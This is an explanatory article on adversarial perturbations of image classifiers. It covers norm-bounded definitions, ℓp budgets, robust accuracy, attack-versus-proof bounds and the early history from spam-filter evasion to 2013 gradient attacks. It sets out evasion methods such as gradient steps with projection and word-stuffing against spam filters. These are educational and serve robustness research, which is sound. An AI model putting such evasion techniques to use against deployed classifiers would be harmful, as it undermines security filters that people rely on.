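# Adversarial perturbations of images: the norm-bounded definition and the discovery of 2013

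## What is an adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an image that makes an image classifier give a wrong label while a person still sees the same picture. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture a class, such as "pig" or "airliner", from a fixed list. Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose settings a computer tunes on labelled examples. In December 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes almost too faint to see could make accurate deep networks misclassify images. They called the altered images "adversarial examples".

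Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) show a typical case. A network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. When a pattern of speckle, multiplied by 0.005, is added to the photograph, the network labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence. The speckle looks like random static, but someone computed it to cause this error. The effect matters because people usually trust a classifier because it is accurate on ordinary pictures, and here an accurate network fails on a picture that looks easy to classify.

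### Images as lists of numbers

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each number runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Researchers usually divide each number by 255, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and write the grids as a single list, x. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so two images that differ slightly in every pixel are nearby points.

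One step on the 8-bit scale is 1/255, or about 0.004, and some perturbations are smaller than that. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reproduces a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after such a perturbation. An ordinary 8-bit PNG file cannot store that perturbation, so an attacker would have to give the network the pixel values directly.

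Three public collections of labelled images recur throughout the research.

| Dataset | Images | Size | Classes | Input values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits in greyscale | 28 × 28 | 10 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 × 3 | 10 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs of objects and scenes | 224 × 224 × 3 | 1,000 | 150,528 |

The 1,000 classes in the ImageNet row are those of ImageNet's annual contest; the full collection has more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories. The photographs come in many sizes, so the last column depends on how a network crops them. The figure of 224 × 224 comes from AlexNet, the network that brought deep learning to prominence in 2012; tutorial slides from Hacettepe University (2017) reproduce the passage of the AlexNet paper that gives it. At that size, an attacker can adjust 192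 times as many values in an ImageNet picture as in an MNIST digit.

### From numbers to a label

A classifier is a function f that takes the list x and returns K numbers, one score for each class. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) defines the predicted label as the class with the largest score. In an invented example with only three classes, the pig photograph scores 4 for "pig", 1 for "airliner" and 1 for "cat". The softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by their total.

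p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

The three exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, so "pig" gets 54.6 out of 60.0, which is 91%.

The loss is a single number that measures how badly these probabilities fit the true label y. It is usually the cross-entropy, −ln p_y, which depends only on the probability of the true class. When "pig" has a probability of 91%, the loss is about 0.09. If "airliner" rises to 99%, "pig" has at most 1% and the loss is at least 4.6.

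A decision boundary separates the images that the network labels "pig" from those it labels "airliner". It is the set of points where the two classes tie for the top score. A perturbation changes the label by moving the image across such a boundary. To find a promising direction, an attacker can compute the input gradient, a list of d numbers, one for each input value. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Together, the numbers give the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

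The pixels with large gradients often differ from the ones a person would pick. *SmoothGrad* (2017) maps a closely related quantity, the gradient of a class score, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter that score. The raw maps look noisy and only roughly match the meaningful parts of the picture.

### Training changes the weights, an attack changes the image

The adjustable numbers inside a network are its weights, which mathematicians collect under the letter θ. AlexNet has 60 million of them. Training keeps the N training images fixed and adjusts the weights to make the average loss small:

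minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σ loss(θ, x_i, y_i)

The search for a perturbation turns this around. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, write it as

maximise over δ in Δ: loss(θ, x + δ, y)

Here δ is the perturbation, a list of numbers as long as x, and Δ is the set of changes that count as small, usually those whose norm (a measure of size) stays under a limit. The weights, which change during training, are now fixed. Pardo and O'Reilly (2022), in *Adversarial Examples*, describe the same contrast geometrically: training moves the decision boundary, while an attack moves the input.

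Both searches use backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how the loss depends on each weight. It can also compute how the loss depends on each input value. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which appeared in the same month as the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, used this for a harmless purpose. Its method starts from a blank image, keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels until the score for a chosen class is high. The result is a picture of what the network has learned to associate with that class.

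An attack can be a short program. The one in *Adversarial Examples*, a set of University of Toronto teaching notes, starts with a 28 × 28 grid of small random values. In each of 1,000 rounds, it adds the grid to an image, clips the sum to the range from 0 to 1, and computes the loss as though a wrong label were the true one. It then adjusts the grid to reduce that loss, under a penalty that keeps the grid's values small.

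Adversarial perturbations are a form of evasion, a term that *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) reserves for attacks on a network whose training is over. Tampering with the training images, which Zhao calls poisoning, is a different kind of attack because it changes the network's weights.

### Four conditions

Let x be an image with true label y. A change δ is an adversarial perturbation for a given classifier if it meets four conditions:

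1. The change is small: the size of δ is at most some limit ε.
2. Someone chose the change in order to cause an error, instead of drawing it at random.
3. The predicted label becomes wrong: the classifier labels x correctly and x + δ incorrectly.
4. The true label stays the same: x + δ still shows a y.

The altered image, x + δ, is the adversarial example.

A car painted with zebra stripes is still a car, but a classifier may well label it "zebra". Even if the painter planned this, the stripes are not an adversarial perturbation, because the change is large enough for any passer-by to see. Sensor noise, such as the speckle a camera adds to pictures in poor light, is not one either, because nobody chose it. Mądry and colleagues report that random noise causes misclassification only a small fraction of the time, while changes in a calculated direction cause it often.

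The third condition excludes ordinary test errors. A network with 98% accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test digits mislabels 200 of them without any perturbation. The fourth excludes perturbations that change the correct label. For example, a short pen stroke can close up a 3 and make it an 8, and a classifier that then labels the image "8" is correct.

Not all published definitions impose all four conditions. The formal definition in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes the first, third and fourth, with a "ground-truth classifier" in place of human judgement. It omits the second, so random noise that happened to meet the other three would qualify. The omission is natural because the definition concerns only points and distances, while choice concerns how someone found δ. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) includes the second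 condition by requiring that the modification be intended to cause a misclassification.

Definitions also differ on what "wrong" means. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three tests in common use. The first checks whether the predicted label has changed, regardless of whether it is right. The second compares the prediction for the altered image with the true label of the original, so an ordinary test error counts as an adversarial example with a perturbation of zero. Zhao uses a definition of this form. The third compares the prediction for the altered image with that image's own true label. This comes closest to what people mean by a mistake, but researchers can rarely apply it because nobody has labelled the altered images.

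So in practice researchers assume the fourth condition without checking it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* explicitly assumes that its perturbations are too small to change the true class, and so keeps the human label of the clean image. This assumption is hard to dispute for a change below one step of the 8-bit scale, but it becomes less safe as the limit ε grows.

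Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, would drop more of these conditions. He coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper, and he now prefers to apply it to any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Under this definition, the input doesn't have to start from a clean image, the change doesn't have to be small, and the attack doesn't have to succeed. If only successful attacks counted, every classifier would have a 100% error rate on adversarial examples by definition, so the rate couldn't be used to compare classifiers. The zebra-striped car is an adversarial example in Goodfellow's sense, but it isn't an adversarial perturbation, which must meet all four conditions.

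### What the attacker wants and knows

*ReabsNet* (2017) calls an adversarial example targeted if the attacker chose the wrong class in advance, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. An untargeted search raises the loss for the true label, while a targeted one, like the Toronto program, lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants.

Every successful targeted perturbation is also a successful untargeted one, but the reverse does not hold. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each picture, and some are close to the correct one, such as a similar breed of dog. An untargeted perturbation may only change the label to one of these. A targeted perturbation that makes the classifier label a pig as an airliner shows much greater control over the output.

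The other distinction is how much access the attacker has to the network. A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient exactly. A black-box attacker does not have the weights. Zhao mentions two ways around this. The attacker can send the network many queries and estimate a useful perturbation from the answers, or build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives white-box and black-box evasion separate sections in its taxonomy of attacks.

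A thought experiment from OpenAI suggests that hiding a classifier's details does not make it safer. When a model outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", a tiny change to the input shifts those percentages slightly, and the gradient gives the direction that increases "cat". If the model outputs only "airplane", a tiny change usually leaves the output the same, so the attacker cannot tell which direction increases "cat". But the model still mislabels the same images as "cat". Hiding the percentages makes the errors harder to find without removing any, so a failed black-box attack is weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

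### Why the effect was a surprise

In 2013, researchers expected a network that recognises objects well not to react to a small perturbation, because such a perturbation cannot turn one kind of object into another. Szegedy and colleagues state this expectation explicitly and also describe a deeper reason for it.

Researchers had assumed that a deep network would give the correct class a high probability for every image within some small enough radius of a training image. This assumption failed for every network tested in the 2013 paper. Many older kernel methods, which judge a new input by its similarity to known examples, rest on the same assumption of smoothness. Researchers took it for granted in deep networks because they valued these networks for generalising much further from their training data. For example, a good network correctly labels a car seen from a new angle, even though the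 image may be far, pixel by pixel, from every car in the training set.

Mądry and colleagues think that adversarial perturbations should not have surprised anyone, because training minimises the average loss over images from some distribution, and nothing in that objective accounts for an adversary. Test accuracy, which Mądry and Kolter describe in *Adversarial Robustness* as one minus the fraction of mistakes during testing, does not account for one either. A score of 99% on 10,000 images covers those 10,000 points and does not directly measure how the classifier handles the points around them. According to *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), some models with high test accuracy do badly under adversarial perturbation, and models that withstand it better often have lower test accuracy.

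This is a good argument against expecting a guarantee, but it doesn't fully explain why a network that withstands a random change should fail under a smaller, chosen one. Ordinary training doesn't require resistance to random speckle either, and networks mostly have it anyway.

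## How is a small change defined?

Researchers measure the size of a change to an image with a norm, a rule that turns a list of pixel changes into one number. This lets them say whether a chosen change is smaller than a random one. They then set a budget, ε, the largest value that number may take. All the images within the budget of an original image form its norm ball. The ball contains quite different images under different norms, so a budget means little without a named norm.

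### Four norms

Let r be the perturbation. This is the letter that Szegedy and colleagues used for what the formulas above call δ. For p of 1 or more, the ℓp norm of a list of d changes is

‖r‖_p = (|r_1|^p + … + |r_d|^p)^(1/p)

As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit, written ℓ∞, only that change matters. The table uses an invented perturbation of a four-pixel greyscale image, r = (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, 0), as an example.

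| Norm | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | three of the four | 3 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.03 + 0 | 0.09 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | √(3 × 0.03²) | about 0.052 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any value | the largest of 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 and 0 | 0.03 |

Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling every change should double a norm but leaves the ℓ0 count unchanged. The count is also ambiguous for colour images, since each pixel holds three values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colours changes. Counting values instead could give 3 for the same pixel.

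The 2013 paper reports the RMS distortion (root-mean-square change per value), which is the ℓ2 length divided by the square root of the number of values. The four-pixel example has an RMS distortion of 0.052/2, or 0.026. The division removes the effect of image size. If every value changes by 0.01, the ℓ2 length is 0.28 for an MNIST digit and about 3.9 for an ImageNet picture, but the RMS distortion is 0.01 for both.

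### What a perturbation at the limit looks like

A small calculation shows how the norm affects the perturbation. Suppose the input gradient of a four-pixel image is (4, −2, 2, −1) and the loss keeps changing at these rates. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 raises the loss most with the following changes.

| Norm | Most damaging perturbation | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.9 |
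| ℓ2 | (0.08, −0.04, 0.04, −0.02) | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 |

Under ℓ∞, each pixel has its own limit, so the attacker changes every pixel by the maximum amount. On a photograph this looks like low-contrast static over the whole picture, including blank areas such as sky. Under ℓ2, the attacker changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, which gives a fainter and less even pattern. Under ℓ1, the most effective attack applies the entire allowed change to the most sensitive pixel.

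An ℓ0 budget limits only how many pixels change, not how much each one changes. An altered pixel can go from black to white, so the changes are easy to see, like a few dead pixels on a screen, even though the rest of the picture is untouched.

Real networks are not this simple, and an ℓ1 perturbation need not be concentrated in a few values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, used an ℓ1 limit of 4 for CIFAR-10. An attacker could reach that limit by changing four values from 0 to 1, or by changing all 3,072 values in an image by 0.0013, a third of one step on the 8-bit scale.

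Shirian and colleagues kept the total budget of ℓ1 attacks fixed and capped the change to any single value. They tested this on 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network. With caps of 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success. The largest change in a typical perturbation fell by 80%, and the perturbation spread over nearly three times as many values. So on these networks, the conspicuous specks come mostly from how the attack programs search. Results were more mixed on networks trained to resist attacks.

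### Two formulations

Researchers pose the search for a perturbation in two ways. The minimum-distance formulation looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise over r: ‖r‖_p
subject to: label(x + r) ≠ y, and every value of x + r lies in [0, 1]

The fixed-budget formulation sets the size in advance. It is the maximisation shown earlier, with the set Δ of small changes written out:

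maximise over r: loss(θ, x + r, y)
subject to: ‖r‖_p ≤ ε, and every value of x + r lies in [0, 1]

Szegedy and colleagues used the minimum-distance formulation with the ℓ2 norm. Their search was targeted, so their first condition was label(x + r) = l for a chosen l. They used L-BFGS, an optimisation method. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) is based on the fixed-budget formulation with ℓ∞. The security researcher Battista Biggio and his colleagues had already bounded the distance in their attacks in 2013.

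Values must stay in [0, 1] because a pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than white. Adding the four-pixel perturbation from before to the image (0.5, 0.01, 0.98, 0.2) gives (0.53, −0.02, 1.01, 0.2), which is not a valid picture. Clipping it gives (0.53, 0, 1, 0.2), so the change that reaches the classifier is (0.03, −0.01, 0.02, 0). Its ℓ∞ norm is still 0.03, but its ℓ2 norm has dropped from 0.052 to 0.037.

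Attacks work better when such limits are enforced during the search than when the finished perturbation is clipped, because the search can compensate for a limit on one pixel by changing others more. Shirian and colleagues compared the two approaches for their cap on single values. Enforcing the cap during the search preserved up to 88 percentage points more of the attacks' success than clipping did.

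In the fixed-budget formulation, the image with the highest loss may still be correctly classified, even when another image in the norm ball is not. Suppose the classifier assigns one image in the ball a probability of 0.40 for the true class and 0.30 for each of two other classes. The label is right and the cross-entropy loss is 0.92. For another image in the ball, it assigns 0.45 to the true class and 0.50 to one rival, so the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. An attacker who returned the image with the highest loss would miss the error. This cannot happen with only two classes, because any misclassified image then has a higher loss than any correctly classified one. With more classes, some attacks replace the cross-entropy with a measure of the gap between the true class's score and its closest rival's.

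### A distance for each image gives accuracy at every budget

The two formulations give much the same information. If the nearest mislabelled image lies at distance 0.04 from x, no perturbation of x smaller than 0.04 can cause an error, but a budget of 0.04 or more allows one that does. The accuracy at any ε is therefore the fraction of test images whose minimum distance is greater than ε.

Suppose five test images have minimum ℓ∞ distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09. The classifier mislabels the first one without any perturbation.

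| Budget ε | Images with a greater distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.03 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0% |

The accuracy at ε = 0 is the clean accuracy. Each run of a fixed-budget search gives one row of this table, so a researcher has to repeat the search to get the other rows.

Accuracy at a single budget can be misleading. Suppose one classifier has a minimum distance of 0.03 for each of four test images, and another has minimum distances of 0, 0, 0.07 and 0.09 for the same images. At a budget of 0.02, the first scores 100% and the second 50%. At 0.05, the first scores 0% and the second still scores 50%. Some papers instead report the average distance, which is 0.03 for the first classifier and 0.04 for the second. These averages don't show that the second classifier gets half the images wrong even without an attack.

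The ranking of real classifiers can also change with ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) re-ranked published robust models at budgets beyond the standard one. On CIFAR-10, 17 models moved at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. On ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places under ℓ∞. They recommend reporting the whole curve of accuracy against ε. Earlier guides, including *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), recommended the same. Most comparisons still use a single ε, probably because one number makes models easy to rank.

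### Robust accuracy and robust risk

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a classifier correctly labels every point in the image's norm ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust classifiers, uses it as the main score.

Robust risk applies the same idea to the loss. Ordinary risk is the average loss over images drawn from some distribution. For robust risk, an adversary first replaces each image with the worst one in its norm ball:

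robust risk = average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖r‖_p ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + r, y) ]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, robust risk equals one minus robust accuracy. With cross-entropy loss, robust risk also reflects how confident the wrong predictions are, and it changes smoothly enough to use for training. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues proposed choosing the weights θ to minimize robust risk, which is the basis of adversarial training.

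The formula takes an average over images, which is easy to estimate from a sample, and a maximum over perturbations, which is hard to compute because a sample may miss the point where it occurs. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but an adversary who searches deliberately might find one straight away.

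### What an attack shows and what a proof shows

No practical method computes robust accuracy exactly for a large network. According to Croce and colleagues, the problem is NP-hard for ℓp balls even with single-layer networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Researchers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy instead.

Suppose that a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. An attack finds perturbations within the budget that fool the classifier on 40 of those 90, so robust accuracy is at most 50%. For 30 of the other 50, a mathematical proof rules out any successful perturbation, so robust accuracy is at least 30%. The status of the remaining 20 is unknown because both the attack and the proof failed on them. A better attack could lower the upper bound of 50%, and a better proof could raise the lower bound of 30%.

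The same reasoning applies to distances. If an attack finds a mislabelled image at distance 0.04, the true minimum distance is 0.04 or less, and only a proof can show that no mislabelled image is closer.

The bound from an attack can be very loose. In 2016 a defence called defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, appeared to cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner designed three new attacks, for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and each succeeded on 100% of the images they tried, which showed that the earlier rate was low because the known attacks were weak.

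A subtler case is the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. The result depended on how hard they attacked it:

| Attack on the same network, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 98.8% |
| one large step | 95.6% |
| 40 small steps | 93.2% |
| 100 small steps, from 20 starting points | 89.3% |

They also tried ℓ2 perturbations, which had not been used in training, and found that the network kept quite good accuracy even at a length of 4.5. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) later contradicted that finding with a new ℓ2 attack on the team's MNIST network. The new attack found a median distance to an error of 1.15, where Carlini and Wagner's attack had found 3.24. Half the images therefore have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 1.15, about a quarter of the length at which the network had seemed safe.

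Serious evaluations therefore combine several attacks and keep the best result for each image. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images where the earlier ones failed. It publishes no lower bounds. Croce and colleagues argue that proofs often badly underestimate robustness, especially for networks that were not trained with the proof in mind, and that good attacks usually come much closer to the true value. Relying on attacks is reasonable for ranking models, but the published scores are still upper bounds on robustness, so a user who needs a guarantee has to use the lower bound, even if it is pessimistic.

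### Where the usual budgets come from

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a principled argument for a particular ε. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so two scenes that differ by less than this at every pixel may well produce the same file. A classifier therefore should not treat x and x + r differently if every element of r is smaller than 1/255 of the range. The argument applies to problems whose classes are well separated, where no image lies on the border between two true labels.

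By the same argument, ℓ∞ is a natural choice, because requiring every element of the perturbation to be smaller than the precision limits the largest change but not how many pixels change. Networks fail even at this scale. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is one step on the 8-bit scale.

But commonly used budgets are several times larger than the argument supports. The last column of the table gives the ℓ2 length of the largest perturbation each budget allows.

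| Dataset | Norm and budget | In 8-bit steps | Greatest ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 76.5 per value | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 per value | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 2.3 per value if spread evenly | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 4 per value | 6.1 |

For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25, which they justified separately by pointing out that the pixels are nearly binary, each representing either "ink" or "no ink". After a change of 0.25, ink is still at about 0.75 or higher and blank paper at about 0.25 or lower, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 would recover the digit almost perfectly. People can also read the altered images easily.

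The same reasoning works for any budget below 0.5, including the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues chose. It fails above 0.5, because an attacker can then turn every pixel the same mid-grey, and no classifier can tell what digit was there. Mądry and colleagues used this to dismiss an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. A classifier gives the uniform grey image a single label, which is right for only about a tenth of the digits, so the attack in that report must have been weak.

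Colour photographs use the whole range of brightness, so rounding does not help, and the case for 8/255 and 4/255 is weaker. Croce and colleagues take their thresholds from earlier literature, on the principle that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball, but they do not derive the particular numbers. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports that perturbed CIFAR-10 images look much like the originals at 8/255. At 16/255 some of them look partly modified, and at 32/255 the changes are obvious and often alter what the picture shows. So 8/255 is below the level at which changes become noticeable, but 6/255 or 10/255 might have worked as well.

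The 8/255 limit is now a convention rather than a measured threshold of human vision. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes ℓ∞ with 8/255 as the most common case for CIFAR and uses it for that reason. A shared limit is useful because it lets people compare a classifier from 2018 with one from 2026.

### Budgets in different norms do not convert

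CIFAR-10 has two standard budgets, and it is tempting to treat them as two versions of the same limit. They are not. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

This is about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Conversely, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5 may change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows. Each ball therefore contains perturbations that the other excludes.

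The maximum ℓ2 length of a perturbation also depends on the number of values in the image. The ImageNet budget of 4/255 per value is half the CIFAR-10 budget, but it permits an ℓ2 length of 6.1, compared with 1.74 for CIFAR-10, because an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values.

A claim of robustness therefore applies only to the norm and budget it specifies. Carlini and colleagues ask people who attack a defence to judge its claim by that norm and budget. If the designers claim robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an attack with an ℓ∞ norm below 0.1 may be useful for understanding the defence, but it doesn't refute the claim.

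### What counts as success

Even after everyone agrees on a norm and a budget, they may disagree about whether a given perturbation has worked, because the three common tests for a wrong label can give different answers. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, give each test a name. Write h for the label that the classifier predicts, c for the true label, and x′ for the altered image. The attack succeeds under each definition if:

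- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x)
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x)
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

An invented one-pixel problem shows the difference between them. The true label is "light" if the pixel is brighter than 0.50 and "dark" otherwise. Classifier A uses this rule, so it never makes a mistake. Classifier B puts the threshold at 0.52, so it mislabels pixels between 0.50 and 0.52 as dark.

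| Case | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, pixel moves from 0.49 to 0.51 | success | success | failure |
| B, pixel moves from 0.49 to 0.51 | failure | failure | success |
| B, pixel stays at 0.51 | failure | success | success |

In the first case, classifier A is right both times because the pixel did change from dark to light, yet two of the three definitions count this as a successful attack. In the second case, classifier B labels the pixel "dark" both times and is wrong the second time. Only the error-region definition counts this as a successful attack. The third case is an ordinary test error with no perturbation.

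In the first case, suppose that the pixel is equally likely to have any brightness from 0 to 1, and that ε is 0.03. The 6% of images with a brightness between 0.47 and 0.53 can cross the true boundary. Under the corrupted-instance definition, classifier A therefore has a robust accuracy of 94%, even though it is never wrong. A classifier could do better on those images only by giving some wrong answers. Under the error-region definition, classifier A has a robust accuracy of 100%.

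Diochnos and colleagues show that the prediction-change definition can also make a classifier look safer than it is. They studied inputs made of random bits, where the true label is "yes" if certain bits are all 1, a rule called a monotone conjunction. Suppose the true rule involves 2 bits and a learning program has produced a rule with 20, including those 2. Changing the program's prediction takes about 10 flipped bits on average, since about half of its 20 bits start at 0. But causing an error takes at most 3. Setting the 2 bits of the true rule to 1 makes the correct answer "yes", while the program almost always still answers "no" because some of its other 18 bits are 0. In the rare case where all 18 are 1, flipping one of them to 0 produces the error. The prediction-change definition thus makes the learned rule look at least three times as robust as it is.

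The definitions usually agree on ordinary images, and Diochnos and colleagues give the conditions. If the true label is the same everywhere in the norm ball, then c(x′) = c(x), and the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions coincide. If the classifier also labels the original correctly, then h(x) = c(x), and all three coincide. Researchers usually attack only correctly labelled images and use a small ε, which meets both conditions.

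Diochnos and colleagues argue that the error-region definition should be the default, because only it guarantees that the model has misclassified the altered image. They accept that researchers may have to approximate it with another definition, since they lack true labels for altered images, but want the approximation kept separate from the definition. RobustBench does roughly this, as its formal test compares the model's prediction for the altered image with the original's true label and relies on a small ε to keep that label valid.

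The norm-bounded definition stops working when the perturbation budget grows. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within a budget of 32/255 often changes what a person sees, but a classifier that changes its label to match is marked wrong. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* therefore sets two goals for budgets around 16/255. The classifier should keep the old label if a person would still give it to the altered image, and switch if a person would now give the image a different one.

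## Who found the effect, and when?

Two groups of researchers found adversarial perturbations separately and published in 2013, about three months apart. Security researchers had studied deliberate evasion of spam filters since 2004. Deep-learning researchers came across the effect while trying to understand what networks learn.

### Spam filters, 2004 to 2006

A spam filter is a classifier with two labels, spam and legitimate mail. The statistical filters of the early 2000s weighed each word in a message as evidence, so a spammer could add words common in legitimate mail to try to get a message accepted. At the MIT Spam Conference in 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed how to find such words for a particular filter. According to Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, random dictionary words did not help a short spam in his tests, but he could isolate specific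 words that made the filter accept it.

His attacker needed feedback on which messages got through. Getting it took a lot of work. A fellow programmer mentioned 10,000 emails that Graham-Cumming had sent to himself. Wittel and Wu thought the attack impractical against a single user but possibly worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter. In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list post, Graham-Cumming (2004) discussed an easier but less effective method, collecting words from web pages where the target's email address appears. About 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own address were "pure ham". He blamed the filters' naivety in accepting a ham word wherever it appears in the message.

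Wittel and Wu compared adding random words to spam with adding better-chosen ones. They made 1,000 versions of one short spam message for each number of added words. A filter called CRM114 caught every version. Another filter, SpamBayes, could label a message "spam", "ham" or "unsure", and the table shows how many versions it labelled "ham".

| Words added | Random dictionary words | Common English words |
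|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 943 |
| 200 | 269 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 858 | 1,000 |

Adding 100 common words got more spam past the filter than adding 400 random ones. Training SpamBayes on the original spam helped only a little: 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words still passed.

Academic researchers then began to state exactly what an attacker could know and do. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game against an attacker who knows the filter and is penalized for each change to a message. Their defence repeatedly retrained the filter on simulated attacks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, compares this to today's adversarial training. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied an attacker who does not know the filter but can send it messages and see how it labels them.

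In 2006, Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis designed a defence against an attacker who could delete a limited number of features from an input and would choose the most harmful ones. They tested it on pairs of MNIST digits, where each feature is a pixel. Deleting a pixel sets its value to zero, so the limit on deletions amounts to an ℓ0 budget. Researchers were therefore already studying bounded, worst-case changes to images seven years before the paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

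The early spam attacks targeted linear classifiers, which multiply each input value by a fixed weight and add up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can start with the words that have the largest weights, and so needs to change only a few. Biggio and Roli call these altered emails the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters. The emails remained readable and were still spam, so their true label had not changed.

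### A gradient attack with a distance limit

By 2013 many security researchers thought that nonlinear classifiers, whose decision boundaries can curve, might be safer than linear ones. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files using a support vector machine (SVM), which keeps its boundary as far as possible from the training examples on either side. They used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows the boundary to curve. Their most aggressive attack on the detector succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suspected that the nonlinearity was protecting it.

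Biggio and Roli concluded instead that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. A nonlinear classifier also has an input gradient, which an attacker can follow. Biggio and Roli tested the idea with Šrndić, Laskov and four others in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017). The team presented the paper in September 2013 at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference; 2017 is the year a copy was posted online.

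Their classifier computes a score g(x) and labels the input malicious if the score is zero or more. The attacker starts with a malicious input x⁰ and solves

minimise over x: g(x)
subject to: d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

This is the fixed-budget formulation, with d_max in place of ε and a distance d suited to the application. Biggio and colleagues minimized the score instead of stopping just below zero, because a defender could block a borderline input by moving the threshold slightly.

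The search repeats three steps until the objective stops improving:

1. Compute the gradient at the current input and scale it to length 1.
2. Move the input a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the objective.
3. If the input is now farther than d_max from x⁰, project it back onto the edge of the allowed region.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with a method that also takes many small gradient steps and projects the result back into the norm ball. Biggio and Roli regard such later attacks as independent rediscoveries.

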